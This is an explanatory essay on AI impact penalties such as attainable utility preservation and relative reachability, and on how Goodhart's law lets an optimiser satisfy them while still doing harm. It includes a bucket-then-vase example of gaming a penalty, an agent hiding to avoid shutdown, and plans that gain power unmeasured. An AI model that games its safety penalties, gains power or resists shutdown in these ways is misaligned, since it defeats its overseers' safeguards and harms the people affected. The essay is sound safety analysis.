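# Goodhart's law and impact penalties: how an optimiser can satisfy a safety measure and still do harm

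## Impact penalties and attainable utility

An impact penalty is a number that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward to keep the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The best-known proposals date from 2017 to 2020. Their designers expect the reward to be incomplete, so they use the penalty to restrain the agent in cases the reward doesn't cover. Each penalty measures a proxy, a quantity that tends to change when harm happens, rather than harm itself. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people start optimising for it. An agent optimises for the proxy when it searches for plans with a high reward and a low penalty.

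### The task and everything else

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. Its designers begin by writing down a reward for its task, called the primary reward, R. They can reward a robot for crossing a room, but they cannot list everything in the room that it should leave alone. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge on its way across, because no designer had thought of a rule about credit cards. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent out for coffee kills everybody in the coffee shop who stands in its way.

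The two robots' objectives don't account for credit cards or customers. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from a point made by Dario Amodei and colleagues, that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Indifference is enough to cause harm, because an optimiser will accept a large disruption to something its objective ignores in exchange for a tiny gain in something the objective rewards.

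A designer can penalise each disruption by name or keep correcting the reward after each accident. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, grant that this can work for an agent confined to a narrow set of environments, but it takes a lot of human labour and they doubt that it scales. A rule against all irreversible actions would stop the agent from making an omelette, because it could not break the eggs. With a penalty instead of a prohibition, the agent may break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but the reward for saving a few seconds on a walk across the room will not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

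*Conservative Agency* (Turner et al.) adds a reason for caring about some accidents more than others. It treats reward design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice what went wrong and supply a better one. A factory robot that rolls to the wrong place wastes one round, but one that wrecks expensive equipment also spoils the later rounds, because no corrected reward will bring the equipment back. In the early rounds, the designers therefore need an agent that gets something done and leaves the correct objective, whatever it turns out to be, still achievable.

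### What the agent could still collect

To turn "still within reach" into a number, researchers use a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

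A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward k steps from now a weight of γ to the power k. With γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps is worth about 0.67 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250 in total.

The most important quantity for what follows is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a), which is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible from then on. Loosely, it is the reward the agent could still collect after this action, whether or not it tries to. A robot that only carries boxes still has a definite Q* for the goal of polishing the floor, because the value depends on how well the robot would do if it tried.

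The attainable utility (AU) of a reward function is how much of that reward the agent could collect from its current situation if it pursued it optimally. Every goal has its own AU at each moment, and the AUs of many goals together are called the AU landscape. Actions and events change this landscape. If the agent breaks a vase, AU falls for every goal that involves vases and stays the same for most others. If the agent walks into the hills, AU rises for hiking goals and falls for goals that require getting to the airport. A windfall of money raises nearly every AU at once, as does any other gain in power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The same event can also affect agents differently. When the sea covers a forest, the AU of survival falls sharply for the deer and rises for the fish.

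In the attainable utility approach, the size of an impact depends on how much a change affects what somebody can do, rather than on how different the world has become. If an agent rearranged a cluster of stars that nobody will ever reach, the physical change would be enormous, but no goal on Earth would be harder to achieve. Losing a set of house keys changes very little physically, but it makes it harder for the owner to get into their home.

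### The AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, charges the agent for disturbing its own AU landscape. The designers supply, alongside the primary reward R, a finite set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to Rₙ. The agent never gets paid for these. It only learns the optimal action values Q₁* to Qₙ* that go with them, and uses them as gauges. There must also be a no-op, an action that consists of doing nothing. For an action a in state s, the penalty and the resulting score are:

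```
           |Q₁*(s, a) − Q₁*(s, no-op)| + … + |Qₙ*(s, a) − Qₙ*(s, no-op)|
P(s, a) =  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                                   Scale(s)

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a)
```

For each auxiliary goal, the penalty takes the absolute difference between the reward the agent could still collect after acting and the reward it could still collect after doing nothing. The sum of these differences is divided by a scaling term and multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0, which converts it into units of primary reward. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

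The usual illustration, which Krakovna and colleagues also use, is an agent that has to get from A to B quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one that involves vases (such as arranging flowers) and one that doesn't (standing at the window). Each has an AU of 10 if the agent does nothing. Walking through the vase leaves the AUs at 4 and 10. A detour leaves them at 9.5 and 10, because it takes the agent slightly farther from the flowers. The task reward is 1.0 for the short route and 0.8 for the slower one. The scale is the sum of the two no-op values, 20.

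| Action | Task reward | AU, goal 1 | AU, goal 2 | Total change | Penalty P | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 1.0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Take the detour | 0.8 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.775 |

Without a penalty the agent breaks the vase, but with λ = 1 it takes the detour, which scores 0.075 higher. For a general λ the short route scores 1.0 − 0.30λ and the detour 0.8 − 0.025λ, so the detour wins once λ exceeds about 0.73. Above λ = 32 even the detour scores below zero, and the agent stays where it is. The penalty protects the vase because the first auxiliary goal happened to depend on one, although nobody told the agent that vases are worth keeping.

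The absolute value is the strangest part of the formula, because it penalises the agent for getting better at things as well as for getting worse. An action that raised the AU of the first goal from 10 to 16 would incur the same penalty as the breakage. Turner and colleagues defend this with a case about shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that, if it does nothing, its operators will switch it off to correct it. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so its AUs under the no-op are very low. Hiding somewhere in the factory would keep them high. A penalty on losses alone would not count against hiding, but the absolute value does, because hiding raises the AUs relative to the no-op. The same feature makes AUP penalise gains in power, because an agent that gains the means to achieve many goals changes many AUs at once. The drawback is that AUP also penalises some harmless and useful improvements.

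The scaling term is there because rewards have no natural unit. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes no optimal policy, but it makes the raw sum of differences ten times as large. To cancel this effect, Turner and colleagues suggest dividing by the penalty of some mild reference action or, when the auxiliary rewards are all positive, by the total of the no-op values, as in the vase example. The choice matters because dividing by a mild action's penalty also cancels any constant added to the auxiliary rewards, while dividing by the no-op total does not. If both goals in the example receive a constant extra reward that raises every AU by 10, the scale doubles to 40 and the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls to 0.15, even though nothing about the vase has changed. At λ = 1, the agent then goes back to breaking it, by 0.85 to 0.79.

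When the penalty is scaled by the no-op total, an action that wipes out every auxiliary ability has a penalty of exactly 1, so λ is the amount subtracted from the primary reward for that action. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designers suspect that R is wrong. They suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent does little or nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the example, a designer who lowers λ from 40 sees the agent take the detour long before λ is low enough for it to break the vase.

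### Whose abilities, and which goals

The correct objective need not be among the auxiliary rewards, and nobody has managed to write it down, but the penalty may still protect it if abilities tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint hinders every objective that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders the production of everything it could have made. If most goals share most of their preconditions, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too. Turner calls this a hope, which seems right, although small gridworld experiments with randomly generated auxiliary rewards gave it some support.

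Every Q* in the formula describes what the agent itself could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that earlier work on side effects, including AUP, considers only the agent's own future abilities, and they propose counting the expected future returns of others in the environment instead. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing the futures that AUP protects as the agent's own options. This does no harm in the vase example, because whatever stops the robot from arranging flowers in the vase also stops its owner, but the formula does not guarantee this kind of overlap in general.

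Even a perfect measure of side effects would be only a proxy for what people care about. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed the problem that avoiding side effects is itself a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and that if everybody likes a side effect there is no reason to prevent it. AUP therefore relies on a chain of proxies. A handful of AUs stands in for the agent's abilities in general, the agent's abilities stand in for those of the people around it, and a loss of those people's abilities stands in for harm.

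*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) raises a more practical objection to impact measures, of which it names attainable utility and reachability as representative. These measures assume that the state of the world can be observed, but an advanced agent in an open-ended environment never observes all of it. The objection is fair to the formula as written, since every term is a function of the state s. Turner and colleagues had already speculated about a way round it. One could train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use the action values it learned to measure its impact in a later, more ambitious task. Those values would cover things that matter in that workplace without requiring a complete description of it, though they might not cover enough.

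### Baselines and relative reachability

An impact penalty compares the result of an action with a baseline, and several baselines are possible. A starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. An inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. AUP as defined above uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had behaved as it did until the last step and then done nothing for that step.

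Each baseline depends on an assumption about where good outcomes come from. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived, and it penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline assumes that events would have gone well without the agent. The stepwise version assumes that they will go well if the agent does nothing from the current step onward, including the ways people respond to what it has already done. Under all three, the agent can also find ways to lower its penalty without reducing the harm.

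One step is often too short to show an action's effects. If an agent sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. Both research groups therefore continue the two branches, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the outcomes. They call these continuations inaction rollouts.

The main rival to attainable utility as a measure of change is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced before AUP existed. The reachability of a state is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Earlier methods had asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, and this had an ugly consequence: after any irreversible act the answer is no, so the agent pays the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every state in the environment, takes the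 amount by which that state has become harder to reach than it was from the baseline, counts gains as zero, and averages:

```
relative reachability penalty = average over all states x of
    max( reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from here, 0 )
```

Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so relative reachability penalises it more. Attainable utility (AU) generalises this measure under certain conditions. If each state has its own auxiliary reward, which is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the AUs become reachabilities. Krakovna and colleagues note that the decision to ignore gains is separate, since one could also use absolute differences with reachability or count only losses with AU. AUP adds freedom in the choice of goals and needs less computation. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or a million values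 in a world of a thousand states, while AUP needs the action values of a few chosen rewards.

### What a good measure has to do

Alex Turner, who devised AUP, pictures impact as a distance between a plan and doing nothing. He wants any measure of impact to be easy to specify, to put catastrophes far away, and to put reasonable plans nearby. If designers could specify the measure only by writing out human values in full, they might as well put those values in the reward and skip the penalty. If reasonable plans were far away, any λ large enough to prevent disasters would also prevent useful work.

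The vase example satisfies all three, though only because of how the numbers were chosen. Two simple auxiliary goals suffice, the detour has a penalty of 0.025, and the breakage has a penalty twelve times as large, at 0.30. The agent therefore does its job and spares the vase over a wide range of λ, from 0.73 to 32. If both auxiliary goals had concerned the window, so that breaking the vase left both AUs at 10, the breakage would have a penalty of zero and a task reward of 1.0, and it would beat the detour at every λ.

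## What it means to overfit a penalty

In another version of the vase example, the penalty changes what the agent does and the vase still breaks. Suppose the two goals are the original ones, but the flower goal accepts any container that holds water, and a plastic bucket is in a cupboard beside the path. The agent can put the bucket out for the flowers and then walk through the vase. This takes a moment longer than walking straight through, so the task reward is 0.95 instead of 1.0. Both AUs stay at 10, so the penalty is zero and the plan scores 0.95 at every λ.

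Without a penalty, the agent would leave the bucket in the cupboard. Once λ passes about 0.17, it fetches the bucket first, but no value of λ makes it take the detour. The designers added the penalty to save the vase, but the penalty measured only the agent's own ability to arrange flowers. The agent preserved that ability, and the owner still lost the vase.

An agent overfits a penalty when it chooses a plan because the plan's measured penalty is low, even though the plan does the harm the designers wanted to prevent. The penalty's blind spot is the set of plans that do serious harm but receive little or no penalty. Overfitting also requires a search that leads the agent to choose one of these plans, so a penalty can have a blind spot without any agent overfitting it.

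The term "overfit" comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches chance features of the data it was fitted to and then predicts new data badly. In the vase example, the two auxiliary goals correspond to the fitted data, and all the goals the designers left out correspond to the new data. The bucket plan does perfectly on the auxiliary goals but badly on at least one omitted goal, the owner's goal of keeping that particular vase.

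### Fitting the world to one goal

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), published under the name TurnTrout, Turner also uses "overfitting" in a broader sense. An agent overfits the AU landscape when it shapes the world to suit its own goal and so makes it less suitable for everyone else's. Some shaping is ordinary, such as setting a table for dinner. One of Turner's drawings shows a more hostile case, in which a newcomer seizes a settlement somebody else built, fortifies it and hires guards. This raises the newcomer's AUs for trading and farming and lowers the builder's. The extreme case is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent rewarded only for paperclips. If it took over the world, AU would be high for its own goal and close to zero for people and other animals.

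The two senses are independent. The bucket plan overfits the penalty but hardly disturbs the AU landscape, since one person loses one vase. A paperclip maximiser with no penalty overfits only the landscape. An agent can overfit both when designers rely on a penalty to deter it from taking over. If it finds a plan that shuts everybody else out without changing the measured AUs, the penalty no longer deters it. Turner has made this point against his own method. Designers who select hard for rewarding plans that gain no power, as their formula measures it, should expect to find plans that greatly improve the agent's ability to achieve its own goal without changing the formula's value. An agent that follows such a plan overfits the AU landscape despite the penalty.

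The conjecture in the essay's title explains why Turner thought a penalty might work. It holds that when the best policy for a misaligned goal is catastrophic, the usual reason is that power helps with the goal. An agent that gains no power would then have little reason to take anything from people. In the comments, Joe Collman objects that this second claim doesn't follow from the conjecture as Turner had worded it. He gives the example that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that doesn't mean they'd live if they had some. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, describes something very close to penalty overfitting. He considers an agent that pursues its goal while avoiding "objective catastrophes", Turner's term for events such as an asteroid strike that ruin the abilities of many kinds of agent at once. Steiner expects this agent to do whatever is worst for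 humans among the things that don't count as objective catastrophes. Turner replied that he had introduced the concept to think with and had not proposed optimising for it directly. That is a fair answer about the concept, but designers of a penalty do have to choose a quantity for the agent to optimise.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so it sets a threshold on the proxy and permits only the states that pass. For an impact penalty, the designers are the regulator, harmlessness is the goal,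 and a low P is the proxy. The paper distinguishes four ways this relationship can collapse.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, then selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. Suppose a thousand plans do equal harm and each should get a penalty of 5, but mistakes in the agent's learned action values add a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each penalty. The penalties are right on average, but the lowest of the thousand will be about 1.8. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both can be right, because the gap between measure and goal is always there, but a designer who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for it by treating a surprisingly low penalty as partly luck. Such mild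 noise also leaves the proxy useful, since plans with lower penalties are still less harmful on average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the designers learned that relationship from too narrow a range of cases. If a robot can only affect the room it works in, auxiliary goals set in that room will register nearly everything it breaks, and the designers may conclude that the penalty tracks harm well. A more capable robot can also do damage outside the room, where those goals may not register it. In other cases the measure behaves differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. A penalty scaled by the no-op total has a similar limit. An action that destroys every auxiliary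 ability in a workshop has a penalty of 1, and the penalty is still 1 if it also destroys the town. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own actions. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it can happen even if the regulator understands the system correctly. In their example, a builder uses a model of the wind to place windmills, then puts up so many that the wind changes. The designers of a factory robot could make a similar mistake by giving it its own generator. Cutting the power used to have a high penalty because it would have hurt the robot's abilities as well as the staff's. Once the robot has a generator, a power cut hurts only the staff, and the penalty is close to zero. A cruder version is to change the measure directly.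 If the designers delete an auxiliary goal because it keeps adding to the penalty of a plan they like, the penalty falls but the plan does as much harm as before.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. One form is named after a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator offers an incentive, and the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. An impact penalty has exactly this form, since it changes the agent's goal from R to R − λP. The agent may respond by finding another cause that moves the metric, as the cobra breeders and the agent with the bucket did. It may also leave the causal structure unchanged and search the available plans for those with good scores, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal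 cobra effect.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection applies strongly here. An agent trained on R − λP is always a second party with its own goal, so all penalty overfitting is adversarial in this sense, although the agent needs no ill will, only a reward that omits something. The other three categories are more informative about a particular penalty because they describe the weakness that the agent's search exploits. Different weaknesses need different repairs, and a fix for a noisy estimate won't be the same as a fix for a set of auxiliary goals that covers only one room.

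### A penalty that misses one harmful plan in a thousand

Suppose an agent can choose among 110,000 plans, of which 10,000 do serious harm and 100,000 are harmless. The penalty is very accurate, since it is near zero for every harmless plan and high for all but 10 of the harmful ones.

Altogether, 100,010 plans pass. An agent that picked one of these at random would do harm about once in 10,000 tries, and designers who tested the penalty on random plans would probably be satisfied with it. But a maximiser picks the passing plan with the highest reward. If the 10 harmful plans that the penalty missed earn more than all the others that pass, it picks one of those 10 every time.

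Between these extremes, the risk depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. The table gives the chance of harm if the agent draws a given number of different passing plans at random and carries out the one with the highest reward, assuming each of the 10 harmful plans earns more than any harmless one.

| Passing plans compared | Chance that the best one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
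| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 65% |
| all 100,010 | 100% |

The penalty is the same in every row. Manheim and Garrabrant note more generally that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at optimising the proxy. How much a better penalty reduces harm also depends on the agent. If the designers shrink the blind spot from 10 plans to 1, the random agent does harm a tenth as often, but the full maximiser does harm as often as before.

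This argument depends on the assumption about reward. If reward had nothing to do with harm, the best of the passing plans would be harmful only about once in 10,000 cases, just like a random one. A connection is plausible because a harmless plan has to leave other people's property, time and money alone, while a plan in the blind spot can use them freely. In Russell's example, a robot sent out for coffee saves time by killing the customers in front of it. Turner's conjecture about power suggests the same connection for larger harms. Neither argument proves that the most rewarding plan the penalty misses will be harmful, but it seems reasonable to fear this when an agent's reward leaves out most of what people value.

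Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, named this kind of selection "Goodhart's curse". It combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis which says that if someone estimates the value of many options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will usually be too high. Poorly understood options make this worse. In Yudkowsky's example, five options are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to one of the bad options about nine times in ten. A penalty has the same weakness wherever the agent's estimates of its own abilities are poor.

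Yudkowsky adds that a correction can have the same fault it was meant to fix. For example, if designers tell the agent to avoid plans whose penalty is uncertain, the search then favours plans for which the agent underestimates its uncertainty. He also says that the exact conditions for the curse are unsettled, though it certainly doesn't hold everywhere. If goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

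### How much margin a penalty needs

A worst-case guarantee can protect against a maximiser, though accuracy on average doesn't. To work out what guarantee is needed, let a plan's gain be its reward minus the reward of the no-op. The no-op then has a gain of 0, and its penalty is also 0. Let B be the largest gain of any plan, and let κ, the margin, be the smallest penalty of any seriously harmful plan. Suppose there is also a useful, harmless plan with gain g and penalty p.

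```
harmful plan:   score ≤ B − λκ,   which is below 0 whenever λ > B/κ
useful plan:    score = g − λp,   which is above 0 only if   λ < g/p

some λ meets both conditions exactly when   B/κ < g/p,   that is,   κ/p > B/g
```

Any λ above B/κ makes every harmful plan worse than doing nothing. If κ is zero, some harmful plan has no penalty, and any such plan that gains reward beats the no-op at every λ. For the agent to do its job as well, the penalty must separate harmful plans from the useful one by a larger factor than the reward does. If the most rewarding harmful plan gains ten times as much reward as the useful one, the least penalised harmful plan must have more than ten times the useful plan's penalty.

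Take B = 100, g = 10 and κ = 5. The designers need λ above 20, and at that weight the useful plan survives only if its penalty is below 0.5. If its penalty is 0.2, any λ between 20 and 50 works.

Suppose the agent searches a little longer and finds another harmful plan, which also gains 100 but has a penalty of only 0.1.

| Plan | Gain | Penalty | Score at λ = 10 | λ = 30 | λ = 60 | λ = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
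| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 4 | −2 | −210 |
| Harmful plan known before | 100 | 5 | 50 | −50 | −200 | −5,400 |
| Harmful plan found later | 100 | 0.1 | 99 | 97 | 94 | −10 |

Before the discovery, λ = 30 was a good choice because the useful plan scored 4 and the harmful one scored far lower. After it, the agent chooses the new plan, which scores 97 against the useful plan's 4. Raising λ doesn't help, because the useful plan has twice the new plan's penalty and so its score falls twice as fast. The margin is now 0.1, and the designers need λ above 1,000 to rule out harm, but the useful plan's score falls below zero at 50, so an agent that does no harm will also do nothing useful.

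The penalty is the same in both situations, but the margin also depends on which plans the agent can find, and it can only shrink as the search widens. Designers who estimate κ by watching a weak agent are therefore likely to overestimate it for a strong one.

The designers could relax the requirement somewhat by forbidding every plan with a penalty above some cap and letting the agent maximise reward among the rest. They would then need only κ > p, because no reward could compensate for exceeding the cap. In the first situation, any cap from 0.2 up to just under 5 is safe. This method also fails for the later plan, whose penalty is lower than the useful plan's, because any cap that excludes the later plan also excludes the useful one.

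### Lowering the penalty weight

In practice, designers don't know B or κ. Turner and his colleagues recommend starting with a high λ and lowering it, and Turner has separately worked out when this is safe. He divides the penalty by a number equivalent to 1/λ and asks in what order plans become optimal as that number rises from near zero and λ falls.

His illustration uses odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. On its own, the newspaper round is worth doing for anyone who values an hour at less than $11.25. But someone who could mow the lawn instead would earn only $25 more for three more hours, so they should choose the round only if they value an hour at less than about $8.33. Harmful plans with high rewards are like the newspaper round. As a designer lowers λ in the first situation above, the useful plan appears at λ = 50, and the harmful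 plan then has to beat that plan as well as the no-op. Its extra gain over the useful plan is 90 and its extra penalty is 4.8, so the optimiser switches to it at λ = 18.75, slightly below the limit of B/κ = 20.

Turner calls the distance between these two points a buffer and proves a lower bound on it. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in reward. Once λ is low enough for a satisfactory plan to appear, the designers can cut it to a third of that value before any catastrophe becomes optimal. They don't need a list of the available plans. He also warns that the buffer is relative, so a starting value such as λ = 1 is not automatically safe. He suggests at first allowing the agent no more impact than making one paperclip requires, then raising the allowance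 by the same small amount each time.

The theorem holds, but its main premise is a claim about the margin, and Turner acknowledges that the reasoning about how catastrophes compare with reasonable plans will remain informal. If the premise is false, the result is worse than a narrow buffer. With the later harmful plan available, a careful designer might start at λ = 2,000 and lower it in small steps. The agent does nothing at 1,900, 1,500 or 1,001. Just below 1,000, its first action is to carry out the harmful plan, so lowering λ gradually gives the designer no warning.

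Turner generally prefers subtracting a weighted penalty to imposing a hard cap, arguing that subtraction tends to keep catastrophes farther away. By the algebra above, this is true if the useful plan earns more than roughly half of B. In the example it earns a tenth, so the cap leaves more room before a catastrophe.

### Do the errors cancel?

A penalty can err in either direction, so its errors might balance out. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* sets out the argument. Let U = V + W, where U is the true objective, V is the proxy and W is the difference between them. Suppose that the agent knows V, but knows only that each possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite, −W. When the agent calculates the expected value of U for any policy, each W cancels with its opposite and only V remains. The agent therefore does best by maximising the proxy, even though it knows the proxy is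 wrong.

Armstrong doesn't think that real proxies are like this. He imagines a nail factory whose agent gets rewards for straight pieces of metal, when the owners want nails. The true objective is V + W, the number of nails. The opposite error would make the true objective V − W, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, and nobody has ever wanted that. People who worry about Goodhart's law already believe that pushing the proxy to its maximum leaves them worse off than some default policy. This belief can be written as a condition on W:

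```
U(default) > U(maximise V)

which rearranges to

W(default) − W(maximise V) > V(maximise V) − V(default) ≥ 0
```

If some W satisfies the condition, −W cannot, so the errors no longer cancel. The agent should then maximise V plus the average of the errors that remain possible, which can be very different from V.

The same test applies to a penalty. Let H be the harm a plan does, in the units of P. The designers want the agent to maximise R − λH, but it maximises R − λP, so the error W is λ(P − H). This error is symmetric only if P is too high as often as it is too low, which might be roughly true over all plans. AUP both penalises harmless improvements in the agent's abilities and misses harms that don't affect its auxiliary goals.

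A penalty of zero can understate a plan's harm but cannot overstate it, because neither penalties nor harm can go below zero, unless one counts welcome side effects as negative harm. If P is zero, the error is −λH, which is zero or negative. An agent searching for low penalties finds these plans and passes over those penalised too heavily, so their errors never offset the others. In the table of 100,010 passing plans, every mistake that could affect the agent's choice was a missed harm.

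Even when errors are symmetric, in the sense that penalties scatter evenly around the true value, as the thousand did around 5, the lowest penalty is probably too low. Armstrong's cancellation requires the true value to scatter evenly around the measured penalty. Designers can adjust the penalties to meet this condition with the Bayesian correction that *Embedded Agency* recommends, but only if they know how harm is distributed among the plans the agent will consider.

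Competition for resources pushes errors in the same direction. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which the true objective is x + 2y, but the proxy is just x, because y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that it matters. Raising x from 2 to 10 improves the true objective from 22 to 30. But x and y draw on a common pool of 20 units, so raising x to 20 forces y to zero and reduces the true objective to 20, lower than at the start. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell with formalising the general intuition that omitting some of what people value can be catastrophic once resources are put to their optimal use. Abilities that no auxiliary goal measures are like y in this example, and the agent can give them up for reward without penalty.

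Knowing the direction of the errors is of limited use. According to another reply to Armstrong, his condition rules out very little, since the agent can switch to a different policy that also scores well on the proxy for bad reasons. The margin calculation shows the same difficulty. Suppose the designers know that low penalties are suspect and add 5 to the penalty of everything except the no-op. The harmful plan found later now has a penalty of 5.1, and any λ above about 19.6 rules it out. But the useful plan has a penalty of 5.2 and survives only if λ is below about 1.9. To separate the two, the designers would have to know which low penalties were wrong.

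## How this differs from a misspecified reward

When the agent puts out the bucket and breaks the vase, both its task reward and its penalty are at fault. The task reward is higher for speed and doesn't depend on the vase, so the agent has a reason to walk through it. The penalty doesn't include the owner's loss, so nothing deters the agent. The fault in the reward is called reward misspecification, which means the stated reward ranks some bad outcome above a good one.

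Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this idea precise. They call a stated reward and the true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designers reward it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the two rooms are worth twice as much to the owner. If they reward it for the attic and the bedroom, the reward still leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

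### What each term is for

Designers use the reward to tell the agent what to seek. They add an impact penalty to limit the damage from a misspecified reward, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The penalty therefore has to work even when the reward is wrong.

A misspecified reward does damage by overvaluing something, and a small error can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose real goal is worth M. The designers mistakenly give it M/20 for each step it spends in a state that is useful only as a means to that goal. If the agent pursued the goal, it would then have to wait a very long time without reward, so it gets the highest average reward by staying in the means state forever.

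A penalty fails when it doesn't register a harm. The bucket plan has a penalty of zero, just as a harmless plan would, so any reason to choose it has to come from the reward. When a reward leaves something out, the omission itself makes harmful plans look better than they are, as it did for the robot sent out for coffee.

The two problems also need different repairs. Designers can repair a misspecified reward by finding what it overrates and lowering that value, often using feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward scores at least as high on the true reward as a reference policy, meaning a trusted way of behaving. To repair a blind spot in the penalty, designers have to change what the penalty measures. If they respond to the broken vase by lowering R whenever a vase breaks,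 they save vases, but the agent may next ruin a rug that neither R nor the penalty covers. An auxiliary goal that depended on all the owner's belongings would make the penalty register the rug too.

### One robot, four cases

The vase example shows how the two faults interact. Suppose the correct reward deducts 1 for a broken vase and the misspecified reward deducts nothing. A complete penalty is 0.30 for any plan that breaks the vase, with or without the bucket. A penalty with a blind spot is 0.30 if the agent walks straight through, but zero if it puts out the bucket first. The table shows the scores at λ = 1.

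| Reward | Penalty | Straight through | Bucket, then through | Detour | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.775 | Safe |
| Correct | Blind spot | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.775 | Safe |
| Wrong | Complete | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.775 | Safe |
| Wrong | Blind spot | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.775 | Broken |

The vase breaks only when the reward and the penalty are both wrong. With the correct reward, the bucket plan still has a penalty of zero, but the agent has no reason to choose it. More generally, a harmful plan that the penalty misses leads to harm only when the reward also favours that plan.

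If designers test an impact penalty on a task whose reward they got right, they will see good behaviour whether or not the penalty works. To learn anything about the penalty, they have to pair it with a reward they know to be wrong.

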